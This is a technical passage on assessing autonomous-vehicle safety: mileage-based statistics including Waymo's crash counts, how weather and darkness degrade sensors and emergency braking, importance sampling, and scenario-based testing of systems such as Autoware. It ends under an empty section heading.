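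Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied a more cautious method to road testing. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any driving, that a system's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favorable prior then puts that 90% at exactly a tenth, and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the system is at least as safe as people start at 9 to 1, and each mile without a death raises them. They reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, after 76 million miles. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. The method can therefore cut RAND's minimum by almost three quarters or nearly double it, depending on how confident the assessor was before the road test.

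A starting confidence of 90% is hard to justify. The maker's record with earlier products might support it. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), for someone with no other information. To reach 90%, a company would need eight earlier driving systems that had all proved ten times as safe as people. Even then, the new system would have to resemble the old ones closely. Simulation and track tests could also support a high starting confidence, provided they cover the conditions that matter.

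### What the latest mileage can settle

Kalra and Paddock called these distances impossible for the test fleets of their day. Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that it would need about 20 years to collect 300 million miles without a death. The fleet has since grown, and Waymo's driverless total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. RAND's hypothetical fleet would need more than two years to drive those roughly 51 million miles.

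This overturns the assumption about fleet size, but Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that a company couldn't collect the evidence before releasing its cars. Waymo drove these miles on public streets, so the public shared the risk while the company collected the evidence.

Waymo published the June figures in September 2026. Its percentages and differences imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

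| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

This is enough to settle all three comparisons for the streets and conditions in which Waymo drives. Three crashes is a small count, but a count that low would be rare if the true average were above nine, and nine is still far below 58. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them so far.

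The figures for single cities are less conclusive. Around Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles, and Waymo's table lists this as a 100% reduction. But the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22. At that human rate, drivers would have about two such crashes in 8.6 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

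Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on them. Its total has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. RAND's human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one has to count. If it were the only death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, and Waymo would need 435 million miles to bring it down to RAND's human rate of 1.09. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that mileage in about spring 2027, if nobody else died.

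Other operators have published less. Baidu (2026) reports more than 240 million fully driverless kilometers (about 150 million miles) for its Apollo Go robotaxis, with one airbag deployment every 14.4 million km. That suggests around 17 deployments, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But Baidu gives no rate for human drivers on the same streets and no count of injuries or deaths, and it doesn't say in its announcement whether the figure includes airbags in other vehicles.

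### Minor crashes as evidence about deaths

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so they provide more data. If deaths fell by as much as serious-injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 95% fewer deaths than human drivers. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that this estimate assumes automated vehicles have the same pattern of crashes as people do.

According to Waymo's own data, its cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than people would have had, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit the back of another. These front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human total. The difference may well be favorable, since intersection crashes are often more violent, but it means the human ratio of deaths to injuries doesn't apply to Waymo.

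Injury rates are good evidence about errors that cause both minor and fatal crashes, such as misjudging a gap in traffic, but poor evidence about faults that cause only severe crashes. If a car failed to recognize an overturned truck at high speed, there might be no earlier minor crashes to reveal the fault.

### Software updates

The analysis so far assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but companies keep revising their software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists this as the first problem with RAND's approach, because every update, perhaps every week, may invalidate the earlier experience. The journal version of RAND's study adds a similar point that was not in the original report. If the technology improves during a long test, the company may have to drive even further, because it is no longer testing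 the same technology.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why engineers can't simply apply a program's old record to a new version, even when the update is meant as an improvement. A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that fault could do any amount of harm. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time. Some large programs eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better. Old evidence is most useful when a change is small and engineers understand how the altered part affects the rest. This condition is hard to meet with a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of scene can change how it responds to others.

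Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per version for reliable comparisons, and that researchers already pool several manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Recent versions count for more in the total because the fleet now drives many more miles than it used to. The pooled miles are used to assess whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before release to judge whether a new version is safe.

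Waymo's fleet is large enough to check some outcomes for each software version. If Waymo replaced its software once a month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. At the current rate, a version would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 64 for human drivers. A version that doubled the rate would have about 23, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the rate had not changed. The pooled rate for all versions would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, so pooling would hide the change. A month is far too short to check deaths. Even if a version had none, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times RAND's human rate.

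A month of driving is also too short to reveal a fault that matters only in rare conditions. If 2% of the 17 million miles were in fog, and an update made injury crashes ten times as frequent there, the updated version would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 11. That difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the monthly total.

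## How much worse do autonomous systems perform in bad weather and poor light?

Learning how a car performs in fog can take years of driving on real roads. On a track or in a simulator, testers can run a system in good conditions, change one thing and run it again. In such comparisons, some cars did as well in bad conditions as in good ones, but one car that stopped in every dry run hit the target in five of six runs with water on its windshield. Most comparisons cover only one part of driving, such as recognizing a sign or braking for a stopped car, so they don't give a failure rate for a whole trip.

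### How weather, light and dirt affect sensors

A camera needs contrast to separate a pedestrian from the road behind them. Fog scatters light into the lens and reduces that contrast, raindrops hide or blur parts of the view, and a low sun can turn part of the image pure white. After dark, the camera depends on street lamps and headlamps for light.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its pulses cross any fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. If 50 m of fog halves the strength of a beam, the echo from a car 50 m away has a quarter of the strength it would have in clear air, and the echo from a car 100 m away has a sixteenth. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists shorter range and fewer measured points as the main effects of rain, snow and fog on lidar.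 Mud or ice on the sensor's window also blocks the pulses.

Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog almost undisturbed and work equally well at night. But radar produces a much coarser image than a camera and can't detect painted lane markings. Reflections off nearby surfaces can also make it detect "ghost" objects that aren't there. Water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

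### Late detection on a slippery road

Bad weather can also make the road slippery, so a car needs more room to stop just as its sensors detect obstacles later. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a February 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this formula for the stopping distance in meters:

d = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

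Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tires and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 30 mph (48 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 26 m to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

The figure for wet roads is pessimistic. The study gives friction coefficients of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, and at 0.6 the car needs only 29 m to stop. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that snow cuts friction by half or more, which would make the stopping distance at least 38 m.

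Suppose fog keeps the car from recognizing a stopped truck until it is 40 m away. On the dry road, the car stops with 14 m to spare. On the slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, it hits the truck at about 16 mph. In clear air, it might recognize the truck at 80 m and stop in time even on the slippery road. A tester who tried fog only on a dry track, and a slippery road only in clear air, would therefore see no crash. The car could avoid the crash by slowing to 20 mph beforehand, since it needs no more room to stop from that speed on the slippery road than from 30 mph on the dry one.

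### The NIST stop sign study

The NIST researchers drove a virtual car toward a stop sign at 30 mph in CARLA, a driving simulator, and fed its camera images to five object-detection programs. Each program gave a confidence score, from 0 to 1, that a stop sign was in view. The researchers set scores below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, roughly the stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay at or above that level.

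The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and compass direction, each at three levels. The researchers combined these with four views of the sign, from unobstructed to heavily obscured, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog density and the sun's height had the largest effects, judged by how widely the confidence values spread under each factor. The lowest sun position was ten degrees below the horizon, so the effect of the sun's height is largely an effect of darkness.

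A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including signs with altered colors and textures. In many scenarios across the two sets, the programs recognized the sign in time. The table compares the clear-weather baseline with seven of the cases that went wrong.

| Sign | Weather and light | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance from which it stayed above 0.75 |
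|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | Clear day | Above 0.75 | More than 25.55 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Rain at night | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Rain and fog at night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Heavy rain and fog at dusk | 0.70 | About 8 m |
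| Altered | Clear day | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance caused a failure even in perfect weather. At 30 mph, a car with a one-second reaction time covers 13.4 m before it starts to brake, so if it recognized the sign from 13.55 m away, it would reach the sign at almost full speed.

In the ambulance scenes, rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only another meter or two, because the programs were already missing the sign for most of the approach. With the altered sign, fog and a low sun cut the confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. The effect of fog therefore depends on what else is in the scene, so a single figure would be misleading.

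These results can't be converted into a failure rate for real driving. The first set used each fog level equally often, but the mix on real roads is very different. CARLA's weather is simplified and its images are not photorealistic. The programs were also trained on a general collection of photographs and had no lidar, radar or map, so a finished driving system might do considerably better.

The researchers also made two real drives with a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. At 25 mph, none of the five programs recognized the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. At 10 mph, they recognized it at about 28 m, lost it at about 10 m and recognized it again at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. Two drives are too few to confirm the simulator's figures, but they show that late and unstable recognition also occurs with real images.

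### Emergency braking with water on the windshield

Tests of production cars include the brakes as well as the sensors. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) covers automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent but otherwise leaves the driving to a person. Testers from AAA, the American motoring association, drove three 2020 models toward a soft dummy car, with and without water spraying onto the windshield. They planned four runs for each combination of car, speed and condition, but stopped after two if the impacts were hard. These are the collisions in the runs they completed:

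| Car | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, spray | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA reports collisions in 17% of runs at 25 mph with spray, compared with none in dry conditions. At 35 mph, the rates were 33% with spray and 17% in dry conditions. The 17% for spray at 25 mph counts the Toyota's two canceled runs as if the car had avoided the dummy. Excluding them leaves two collisions in ten runs, or 20%.

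Nearly all of the difference comes from the Toyota, which had no collisions in eight dry runs and five in six runs with spray. If those five collisions had been distributed at random among the 14 runs, all five would have fallen in the spray runs about once in 330 times. The other two cars together had two collisions in 16 dry runs and one in 16 runs with spray. The average for all three cars therefore overstates the effect of spray on these two and greatly understates its effect on the Toyota.

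Even in dry conditions, the Toyota stopped an average of only 0.6 feet (about 18 cm) short of the dummy in the 35 mph runs. Each of those runs counts as a success, but slightly weaker braking would have caused a collision.

The spray reproduced only some of the effects of rain. The road and the radar covers stayed dry, so the cars didn't have to cope with longer braking distances or water on the radar. Artificial rain is also hard to make realistic. When the testers instead put dirt and insect remains on the glass in front of the cameras, none of the cars hit the dummy.

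AAA also tested lane keeping at 45 mph, with a fourth car added and the driver holding the wheel only lightly. With spray on the windshield, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

Darkness has been a bigger problem than rain for systems that brake for pedestrians. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports the institute's first nighttime ratings, from 2022. Cars that earned no credit barely slowed, or didn't slow at all, in several scenarios with either low or high beams. According to the trade magazine FenderBender, 12 vehicles received a basic rating or no credit at night, and eight of them had earned one of the two highest ratings in daylight.

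Crash records show a similar difference. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. But an IIHS study described in FenderBender's report found no difference in crash risk between cars with and without the system on unlit roads at night. This matters because about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen at night.

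Newer cars perform much better at night. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that cars traveling at 25 mph avoided an adult dummy crossing in front of them in 60% of night runs, compared with none in similar tests in 2019. By day, they avoided a dummy in high-visibility clothing in 95% of runs, according to AAA's *Pedestrian detection technologies show improvement at nighttime*. The collision rate at night was still about eight times the daytime rate, although the difference in clothing makes this comparison approximate.

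IIHS has since combined day and night performance in a single pedestrian rating, according to its release *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards in latest ratings*. By March 2026, 45 models had earned the higher of its two annual awards (IIHS, 2026), which requires a good pedestrian rating under IIHS's 2026 award rules. A car can earn a good rating without avoiding the pedestrian dummy in every run. Five models in one group of electric vehicles earned it, but only the two Teslas avoided the dummy every time, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs*. The others avoided it in most runs and slowed considerably in the rest.

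A small change to the test can produce very different results. Carscoops' *This One Toyota Dodged Every Pedestrian In AAA's Latest Night Test* reports that when AAA dressed the pedestrian dummy in high-visibility clothing at night, a Honda Accord hit it in all five runs and a Tesla Model 3 avoided it in all five. The clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see, so testers can't judge which conditions will be hard for a machine by how hard they are for humans.

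### From detection scores to crashes

Much of the research on degraded sensors measures detection scores rather than collisions. A typical robustness benchmark adds artificial fog, snow or noise to recorded images or lidar scans, then scores the same programs on the clean and degraded versions. One benchmark that Possenti and colleagues review uses 27 kinds of corruption. Their own software can add 94 effects to camera, lidar and radar recordings, at four levels of severity.

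A fall in the detection score doesn't tell us how many more crashes to expect. Suppose a program misses a stop sign in 10% of images in clear weather and 30% in fog, and the car only has to recognize the sign in one of ten images to stop in time. If the misses were independent, the program would miss the sign in all ten images about six times in a million approaches in fog, compared with once in ten billion in clear weather. The chance of missing the sign would still be tiny in fog, although it would be about 59,000 times as high as in clear weather.

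But misses in successive images are rarely independent. A program that misses a sign because a parked ambulance hides it will probably miss it in the next image too. If the program detects the sign in either all ten images or none, the car misses the sign on 30% of approaches in fog. The same detection score can therefore mean a failure rate of six in a million or three in ten. To find out which is closer, testers have to follow whole approaches, as the NIST study did, instead of scoring separate images.

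A car can also detect an obstacle in time and still hit it. In the Toyota's worst run with spray, it gave a warning 132 feet from the dummy and began braking at 77 feet, both close to its averages without spray, but it hit the dummy at 22 mph. The road was dry, so the car must have braked less firmly or released the brakes. A test of detection alone would have counted this run as a success.

*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the regulator NHTSA, compared how degradation affects sensors with how it affects the cars that depend on them. The researchers imitated lasting dirt, damage and poor repairs. For the whole-car tests, they placed panels coated with materials such as road tar, body filler and spruce needles in front of the radars of three production cars.

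In one car, 6 of 14 panels disabled both the collision warning and emergency braking. In the other two cars, both functions worked with all 15 panels. Some of the coatings that disabled the first car's braking had changed the sensors' output only slightly in separate tests, so a sensor test alone would not have predicted which car would fail. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the first car may have relied more on the strength of the radar echo, which varied more than the measured position of the target.

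### Combining sensors and slowing down

Fog, darkness and dirt affect each type of sensor differently, so a car can use one type to compensate for another. Possenti and colleagues cite systems that combine camera, lidar and radar data to improve detection in fog, and others that rely less on a sensor when its data become unreliable.

But a system with several sensors can still fail. All three cars in the study by Stowe and colleagues had a forward camera and a radar, including the one whose braking failed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, worked in all three with every panel. Stowe and colleagues think this is because the camera helped and the system had more time to identify the car ahead. Emergency braking has to identify a stationary car within a few seconds.

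A car can also adapt its driving to the conditions. Yang and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which interprets images and produces text, to classify the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting every two seconds. These classifications set limits on braking, steering and following distance, and a separate controller drives within those limits. In simulation, the system completed every trial and did better than a conventional controller. Adjusting for slippery surfaces and adjusting for poor visibility both helped.

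The result shows how much a car can gain from driving more cautiously, but the system depends on recognizing the conditions. Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same categories, with road surfaces labeled dry, wet or snow-covered. Black ice has no label and can look like a wet road. If the system classified it as wet, the car would drive as if it had far more grip than it does.

### Noticing that the sensors have degraded

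Degradation detection is the function by which a system notices that it can no longer see well enough. It can then slow down, stop or ask a person to take over. If a car is safe whenever it notices the problem, fog adds this much to its overall failure rate:

share of driving in fog × share of that fog the car fails to notice × failure rate in unnoticed fog

Halving the share of fog that goes unnoticed prevents as many failures as halving the failure rate in unnoticed fog. An engineer who works only on perception can lower only the failure rate.

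False alarms limit how sensitive degradation detection can be. Suppose fog blinds a car for 1% of its driving time, and the car's detection function raises an alarm during 95% of that time and 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of the alarm time would then be false. False alarms could leave a driverless taxi's passengers at the roadside in good weather, and the driver of a supervised car could learn to ignore warnings. The maker can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the car will then miss more of the real fog.

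In tests by Stowe and colleagues, one car was slow to report a fault, and another gave warnings even though its emergency braking worked with every panel. When the researchers put a heavily coated panel back on the first car, whose braking had failed, and repeated the test, it took about three runs, or 15 minutes, to report a fault. At 60 mph, it would have covered 15 miles in that time. These cases involved lasting dirt and damage, so fault warnings might come faster or slower in sudden fog.

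Combining sensors can make degradation harder to notice. Possenti and colleagues point out that a system may compensate for a bad sensor without identifying which one is bad. For example, a car with a camera that can barely see could follow traffic by radar, and the problem would appear only when the car had to find a lane marking.

Comparing several detection programs doesn't solve this either. The NIST researchers treated disagreement among their five programs as a sign of unreliable perception, and it often accompanied poor results. But in the 25 mph drive, a person blocked the camera's view of the stop sign, and all five programs failed to detect it. An alarm based on disagreement would not have gone off, and a check of image quality might also have missed the problem because the camera was working normally.

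A federal inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility is also examining whether the system detects when conditions degrade its performance. Track testers can measure this detection by recording when each car warns its driver or slows down, as well as whether it hits the dummy. Two cars that collide in fog pose different risks if one warned its driver ten seconds earlier and the other gave no warning.

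## How can rare conditions be tested without waiting for them?

If fog makes up 2% of driving, a test fleet has to cover 50 miles to get one mile of fog. Engineers can instead produce fog on a track or in a simulator and test in it as often as they like. The raw failure rate then depends on how much of the testing they do in fog, so they have to convert it into a rate for real driving. They also need evidence that the car would behave the same way in real fog.

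### From a situation to a failure rate

Scenario-based testing starts with a situation described in words, such as a car cutting in ahead of the vehicle under test. Engineers decide which quantities can vary, such as the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, and set a range for each. They then pick a value from each range, say a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 10 km/h, and run that exact case. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call the situation with its ranges a logical scenario and the exact case a concrete one.

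They measure safety by the probability of failure per scenario, the chance that the system fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from the mix it will meet in use. The calculation is the same as for the delivery vehicle's mixed failure rate, with logical scenarios in place of kinds of weather. A company that has tested every scenario on its list still can't calculate an overall failure rate unless it knows each scenario's share of use.

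### Importance sampling

Suppose engineers make 1,000 simulated trips, half of them in fog. The vehicle fails 10 times in fog and once in clear weather, so the raw failure rate is 1.1%. With importance sampling, the engineers weight each trip by its condition's share of real use divided by that condition's share of the test. To estimate the failure rate in real use, they add up the weights of the failed trips and divide by 1,000.

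| Condition | Trips | Failures | Failure rate | Weight if fog is 2% of use | Weight if fog is 10% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Clear | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.96 | 1.8 |
| Overall failure rate | | | 1.1% (raw) | **0.24%** | **0.38%** |

The same 1,000 trips give a failure rate of 0.24% for one customer and 0.38% for another. The test can't show which figure applies, because the engineers chose how much fog to include. They have to get the real share of foggy trips from weather records or from vehicles in service.

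The 0.24% estimate is also less certain than it might seem from 11 failures, because 83% of it comes from the one failure in clear weather. One failure in 500 trips is compatible with a clear-weather failure rate of up to 0.95%, which would put the overall rate near 1%. Running 1,000 trips in the ordinary mix of conditions would have estimated the overall rate slightly better, with a typical random error of 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.20.

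Extra foggy trips help engineers measure the failure rate in fog. Only about 20 of 1,000 ordinary trips would be foggy, and the vehicle would have a two-in-three chance of completing all 20 without a failure. Oversampling fog also improves the overall estimate when fog causes most of the failures. In this example, the overall estimate would be most precise with about 6% of the test trips in fog if fog makes up 2% of use, and 26% if it makes up 10%. But engineers can work out the best split only if they already know the failure rates. Methods that learn where to sample first need many examples of failures (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020).

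### Mixing targeted and ordinary tests

Targeting can go wrong when engineers misjudge where the failures are. Suppose they focus on fog and give low sun only 0.05% of the test trips, although it makes up 5% of use. Each low-sun trip then has a weight of 100. In a test of 1,000 trips, one failure in low sun would raise the estimated failure rate by 10 percentage points. More probably, the test would include no low-sun trips, and the estimate would leave out the risk of failure in low sun.

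DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to limit this problem. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, developed it with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. First, a statistical model predicts which untested conditions will cause failures and how uncertain each prediction is. It picks new tests near the boundary between success and failure, where a small change in conditions can alter the outcome. Engineers then draw a fraction α of the main test from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from the ordinary mix. The weight of each test is

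share in use / (α × share in targeted tests + (1 − α) × share in use)

A failure's weight can never exceed 1/(1 − α), where 1 − α is the share of tests that are ordinary. If half the tests are ordinary, no failure can have a weight above 2. The fog test above is such a mix, equivalent to 490 targeted trips in fog plus 510 ordinary trips, about 10 of which would be foggy anyway.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. The researchers took starting positions and speeds that would be safe if the car braked hard, at 8 m/s², and then simulated it braking at only 3 m/s². The car crashed from 0.845% of these starting conditions. Their upper bound on the crash rate approached this figure much faster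 than a bound from ordinary sampling.

Targeting helped less with the second system, a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulated flights, the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.38% with targeting and 1.43% without, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%. Some failures fell outside the modeled dangerous region, but the ordinary flights still covered them.

Both systems failed about once in a hundred runs, far more often than crashes happen on the road. Targeted testing also has to produce failures before it can tighten the bound. With no failures, Dietrich and colleagues' formula gives a 95% bound of about 8.6/n multiplied by the largest possible weight, compared with 3/n under the simple rule for ordinary tests. Even when there are failures, the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the engineers have the right operational profile, as DNV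 says.

### Why neither scenarios nor miles always win

Engineers also use tests to find faults and fix them. Zhao and colleagues show that whether chosen scenarios find more faults than ordinary driving depends on where the faults are.

They consider a system with a single fault, which engineers fix completely if a test reveals it. Suppose the fault causes a failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios. After t scenarios drawn at random from the mix in use, the expected failure rate is

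q(1 − q)ᵗ

This is the original failure rate times the chance that no test revealed the fault. If engineers instead divide the t tests equally among n logical scenarios, and the fault appears in only one of them, the expected rate is

q(1 − d)^(t/n)

Here d is the chance that one test in the affected scenario reveals the fault.

For example, suppose 1,000 tests are divided equally among 20 logical scenarios, and a fault causes a failure in 2% of the cases in one of them. That scenario gets 50 tests, which have a 64% chance of revealing the fault. If the 1,000 tests are instead sampled at random from use, a scenario that makes up 0.5% of use gets about five tests, which have only a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A scenario that makes up 30% of use gets about 300, which are almost certain to reveal it. The two methods are about equally likely to reveal the fault when the scenario makes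 up 5% of use, because both then give it about 50 tests.

The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of a test. In the example, the common fault causes 60 times as many failures in use as the rare one. A company could fix dozens of rare faults from its scenario list and gain less safety than from fixing one fault that shows up in everyday driving. The model leaves out incomplete repairs and repairs that introduce new faults, but including them would not make either method better in every case.

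### The October 2026 behavioral assessment

A team based mainly at the University of Michigan combined a list of scenarios with simulated everyday traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and Part II gives results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system. The researchers note that Autoware.Universe may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

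The first part tests 14 skills, like a driving exam. To choose cases for the cut-in test, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded each combination of gap and speed by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, and they tested the riskier cases more densely. Autoware drove each case three times and failed the skill if it collided even once. This part doesn't use importance sampling or give a crash rate.

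Autoware passed six of the 14 skills, with no collisions in 858 runs. These are the other eight:

| Situation | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| Another car turns left across its path | 297 | 56% |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 120 | 6.7% |
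| Another car turns right | 216 | 2.8% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 2.6% |

Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, so testing only crosswalks would have missed its worst result. The number of runs also matters. In the left turn, 2.6% of runs had a collision, so a tester who made only 20 runs would see no collisions about 60% of the time.

Generalizing from a pass still requires an assumption about the cases between those tested. The researchers assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and they count fewer cases as similar when the case is hard. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns against the stronger assumption that a system that passes the hardest case will also pass easier ones. This is often true of simpler machines but not of driving systems in general. The Michigan team also tests low-risk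 and medium-risk cases, which gives some protection against wrongly assuming that a car will pass them.

The second part places the car in simulated traffic on a virtual copy of the university's test track, with junctions, roundabouts and a main road. Before adding Autoware, the researchers adjusted the simulated human drivers until they crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. Importance sampling then makes dangerous moments more common. At each step, the simulator estimates how likely each nearby driver is to make a dangerous move and how likely that move is to cause a crash. It multiplies the two probabilities, picks the driver with the highest result and makes that driver's dangerous move more likely, while everyone else drives normally. If a driver would normally have a 1 in 10,000 chance of running a red light and the simulator raises it to 1 in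 10, a lap in which the driver runs the light is given a weight of 0.001.

Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's weighted crash rate was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of one every 333,000 miles. A system this unsafe would also have crashed often enough in ordinary simulated traffic to measure its crash rate. Importance sampling would save much more time when testing a system as safe as a human driver.

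The test conditions were also easy in some respects. The simulated trips took place in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around the vehicle, so the crash rate reflects its decisions but not errors in sensing.

The simulated traffic also revealed problems the researchers were not looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around an entering car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular position. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had the right of way, even if an aggressive driver was clearly not going to stop. In a third case, it stopped in the middle of an intersection because it expected a car facing a red light to drive through, a limitation already documented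 in its manual. The first and third problems left the car blocking the road without hitting anything, so a crash rate would not include them.

The team also ran small tests on the real track. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases. But a system that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. A Lincoln running Autoware crashed in ways similar to those in simulation. However, the other cars were virtual and the team again bypassed perception, so this agreement is no evidence about the sensors.

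### What natural rain does an artificial shower represent?

Artificial rain at a test site avoids some of the problems of simulation, but the rain that falls may not match the intensity setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* cites measurements at a German facility where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. At a French facility, a setting of 175 mm per hour produced 139 mm per hour.

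The researchers then measured rainfall in a facility of their own at 45 points within an area of 2.4 by 7.2 meters, using a single setting labeled "drizzle". The average rainfall on each of six straight paths through this area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour. A car could therefore encounter about two and a half times as much rain by driving less than two meters to one side.

The artificial rain also contained many small, slow drops, whereas in natural rain larger drops fall faster. The researchers compared the size and speed of the drops along each path with more than 10,000 one-minute samples from a year of rain in Zhengzhou, China, to find the natural rain that the path best represented. They scored the match at each point, with 1 for a perfect match, and gave points with higher scores more weight in the average.

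| Path | Average rain measured (mm/h) | Equivalent natural rain (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

The researchers also compared a lidar's response to a dummy 20 m away with recordings of the same lidar model and a similar dummy in natural rain. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received more points from the dummy there than in comparable natural rain, so a test on that path could make the sensor look better than it is. They preferred paths IV and VI, where the rain was steadier and the lidar's response was closer to normal, even though the drops scored below 0.5.

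These differences affect both the limits of a system's ODD and its weighted failure rate. If engineers tested on path II and accepted the measured 15.8 mm without correcting it, they might approve the car for heavier rain than the test represented. They would also weight its failures by the wrong share of driving. The study checks only lidar, in one setting at one facility, so engineers could use its method elsewhere but not its numbers.

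### What comparisons with real runs can establish

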